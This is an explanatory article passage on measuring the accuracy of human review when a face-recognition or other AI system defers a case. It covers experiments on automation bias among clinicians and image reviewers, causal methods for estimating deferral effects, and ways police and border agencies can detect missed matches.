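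The last approach seems best, although someone has to write the criteria. An agency could give the same pictures to its best reviewers and to several algorithms. The original "inconclusive" was a missed opportunity if they reliably reach the right answer, and the right call if they can't. For referred cases, the agency can avoid most of the argument by following each one to its final decision. It should also publish the number of right, wrong and undecided cases so that readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer.

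Missing answers and the choice of examiners can also distort an error rate. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that black-box studies rely on volunteer examiners, and that these examiners do not skip questions at random. It concludes that the studies can't support an error rate for a whole discipline. An agency that lets its reviewers opt out of a test or choose which pairs to skip will have the same problem.

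### Does it matter what reviewers are told?

Researchers often evaluate deferral by using past records of how people and the machine each answered the same cases to calculate how well a combined system would have done. Because the two are never tested together, this method assumes that reviewers judge a referred case as they would any other.

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people's accuracy changes when they know an AI has deferred. They asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 pictures from wildlife cameras. The AI had deferred on every picture, and the researchers chose the pictures so that its own guess was right for half of them. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Perhaps they looked harder at pictures they expected to be difficult, though the study didn't test this.

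Showing people the AI's guess lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other conditions. The volunteers who had labelled such pictures for an earlier project were right about 96% of the time. They were different people and had mostly seen easier pictures, but the gap suggests that accuracy on ordinary cases may not predict accuracy on referred ones.

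Telling people that the machine abstained can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three illnesses, and an AI rated how likely each one was. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the decisions where this message appeared or would have appeared.

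| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the illness was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. Experience may help, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

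A face reviewer might likewise read "the system could not decide" as "probably not a match". In the identity check above, if the message made reviewers turn away another 11% of the genuine users they see, the whole process would make about 149 mistakes instead of 117. The two experiments did not use faces, and their results conflict. An agency should therefore test its own wording by showing the same cases to some reviewers with the message and to others without it.

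### Testing a policy in real use

Owners can mix cases with known answers into normal work, as White and colleagues suggested for candidate lists. Volunteers who pose as impostors should start at the camera or the upload page, so that the test covers the threshold, the review and any fallback together. If none of 100 volunteers gets through, the true success rate for impostors could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 volunteers, with none getting through.

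A second reviewer can also recheck a random sample of cases without knowing the first decision. The sample should include cases that the system decided alone, because nobody else looks at them. In the example, the system accepted five impostors among 9,605 people, so a random 1% sample would include any of them only about one time in 20. Rechecking many cases close to the threshold and a few elsewhere is more efficient, but the estimate then has to account for the different sampling rates. If a reviewer rechecks half of the cases in one score range and finds two impostors, the estimate for that range is four. Two people may both accept the same lookalike, so this method probably underestimates errors unless the second reviewer has better evidence, such as documents.

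A randomised trial is the most direct way to compare two policies. A bank could send a random half of its doubtful cases to reviewers and ask for a new photograph in the other half, then compare mistakes, delays and complaints. If staff chose which cases to send for review, they might pick the hardest, which would make review look worse than it is. Police can't reasonably decide at random whom to arrest, but they can randomise whether reviewers see a score or a message.

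*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the effect of deferral without a trial. In the simplest case, the system records its own answer even when it defers, so its owner can compare that answer with the human's for each deferred case. Suppose that the machine in the example would have accepted all 320 doubtful users. It would have been right about 290 of them (91%), whereas the reviewers were right about 218 (68%), so deferral lowered accuracy on those cases by 22 percentage points. The usual comparison of the whole process with the machine alone shows a drop of only 0.7 points because it spreads the effect over all 10,000 cases. The method can also use harm in place of accuracy, and on the harms assumed above, review does better than accepting everyone.

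If the machine's answers to deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral cut-off. If the machine is right 90% of the time just before the cut-off and reviewers are right 94% of the time just after it, deferral raises accuracy by about four percentage points for borderline cases. The design does not measure the effect on cases far from the cut-off. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, so it would fail if the service also asked everyone beyond that point for a new photograph.

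Palomba and colleagues tried both approaches on seven deferral methods and five datasets. On chest X-rays, deferring to humans raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. On pictures of galaxies, the machine was better than the humans, and deferral reduced accuracy unless the machine kept at least 70% of the cases. Many estimates at the cut-off were too uncertain to show any effect, so an agency would need many borderline cases to detect one. The human answers also came from existing datasets, so the experiments don't measure how people might behave differently when they know a machine has deferred to them.

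### The people nobody flagged

All of these methods need the right answer for each case. Police records don't contain it for people whom the system never flagged.

The share of alerts that officers confirm does not measure how many people a system misses. Suppose 100 people on a watchlist walk past each of two camera systems. The first flags 50 of them and one stranger, and the second flags 90 of them and one stranger. Officers would confirm 98% of the first system's alerts and 99% of the second's, although the first misses half of the people on the watchlist and the second misses a tenth.

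Arrests are a poor measure of whether a match was correct, because they depend on what officers did after the alert. Police can arrest the wrong person, or release the right one for lack of evidence. If officers made the arrest because of the match, counting it as proof that the match was correct is circular.

To measure misses, testers have to know who the unflagged people are. For live cameras, police can use volunteers, as in the Essex test. A border agency can pick travellers at random from those the gate accepted and check their documents thoroughly. For searches of old footage, police can use pictures from solved cases in which DNA or phone records established who the person was. Solved cases will probably make the system look better than it is, because police are more likely to solve cases with good pictures and suspects they already know.
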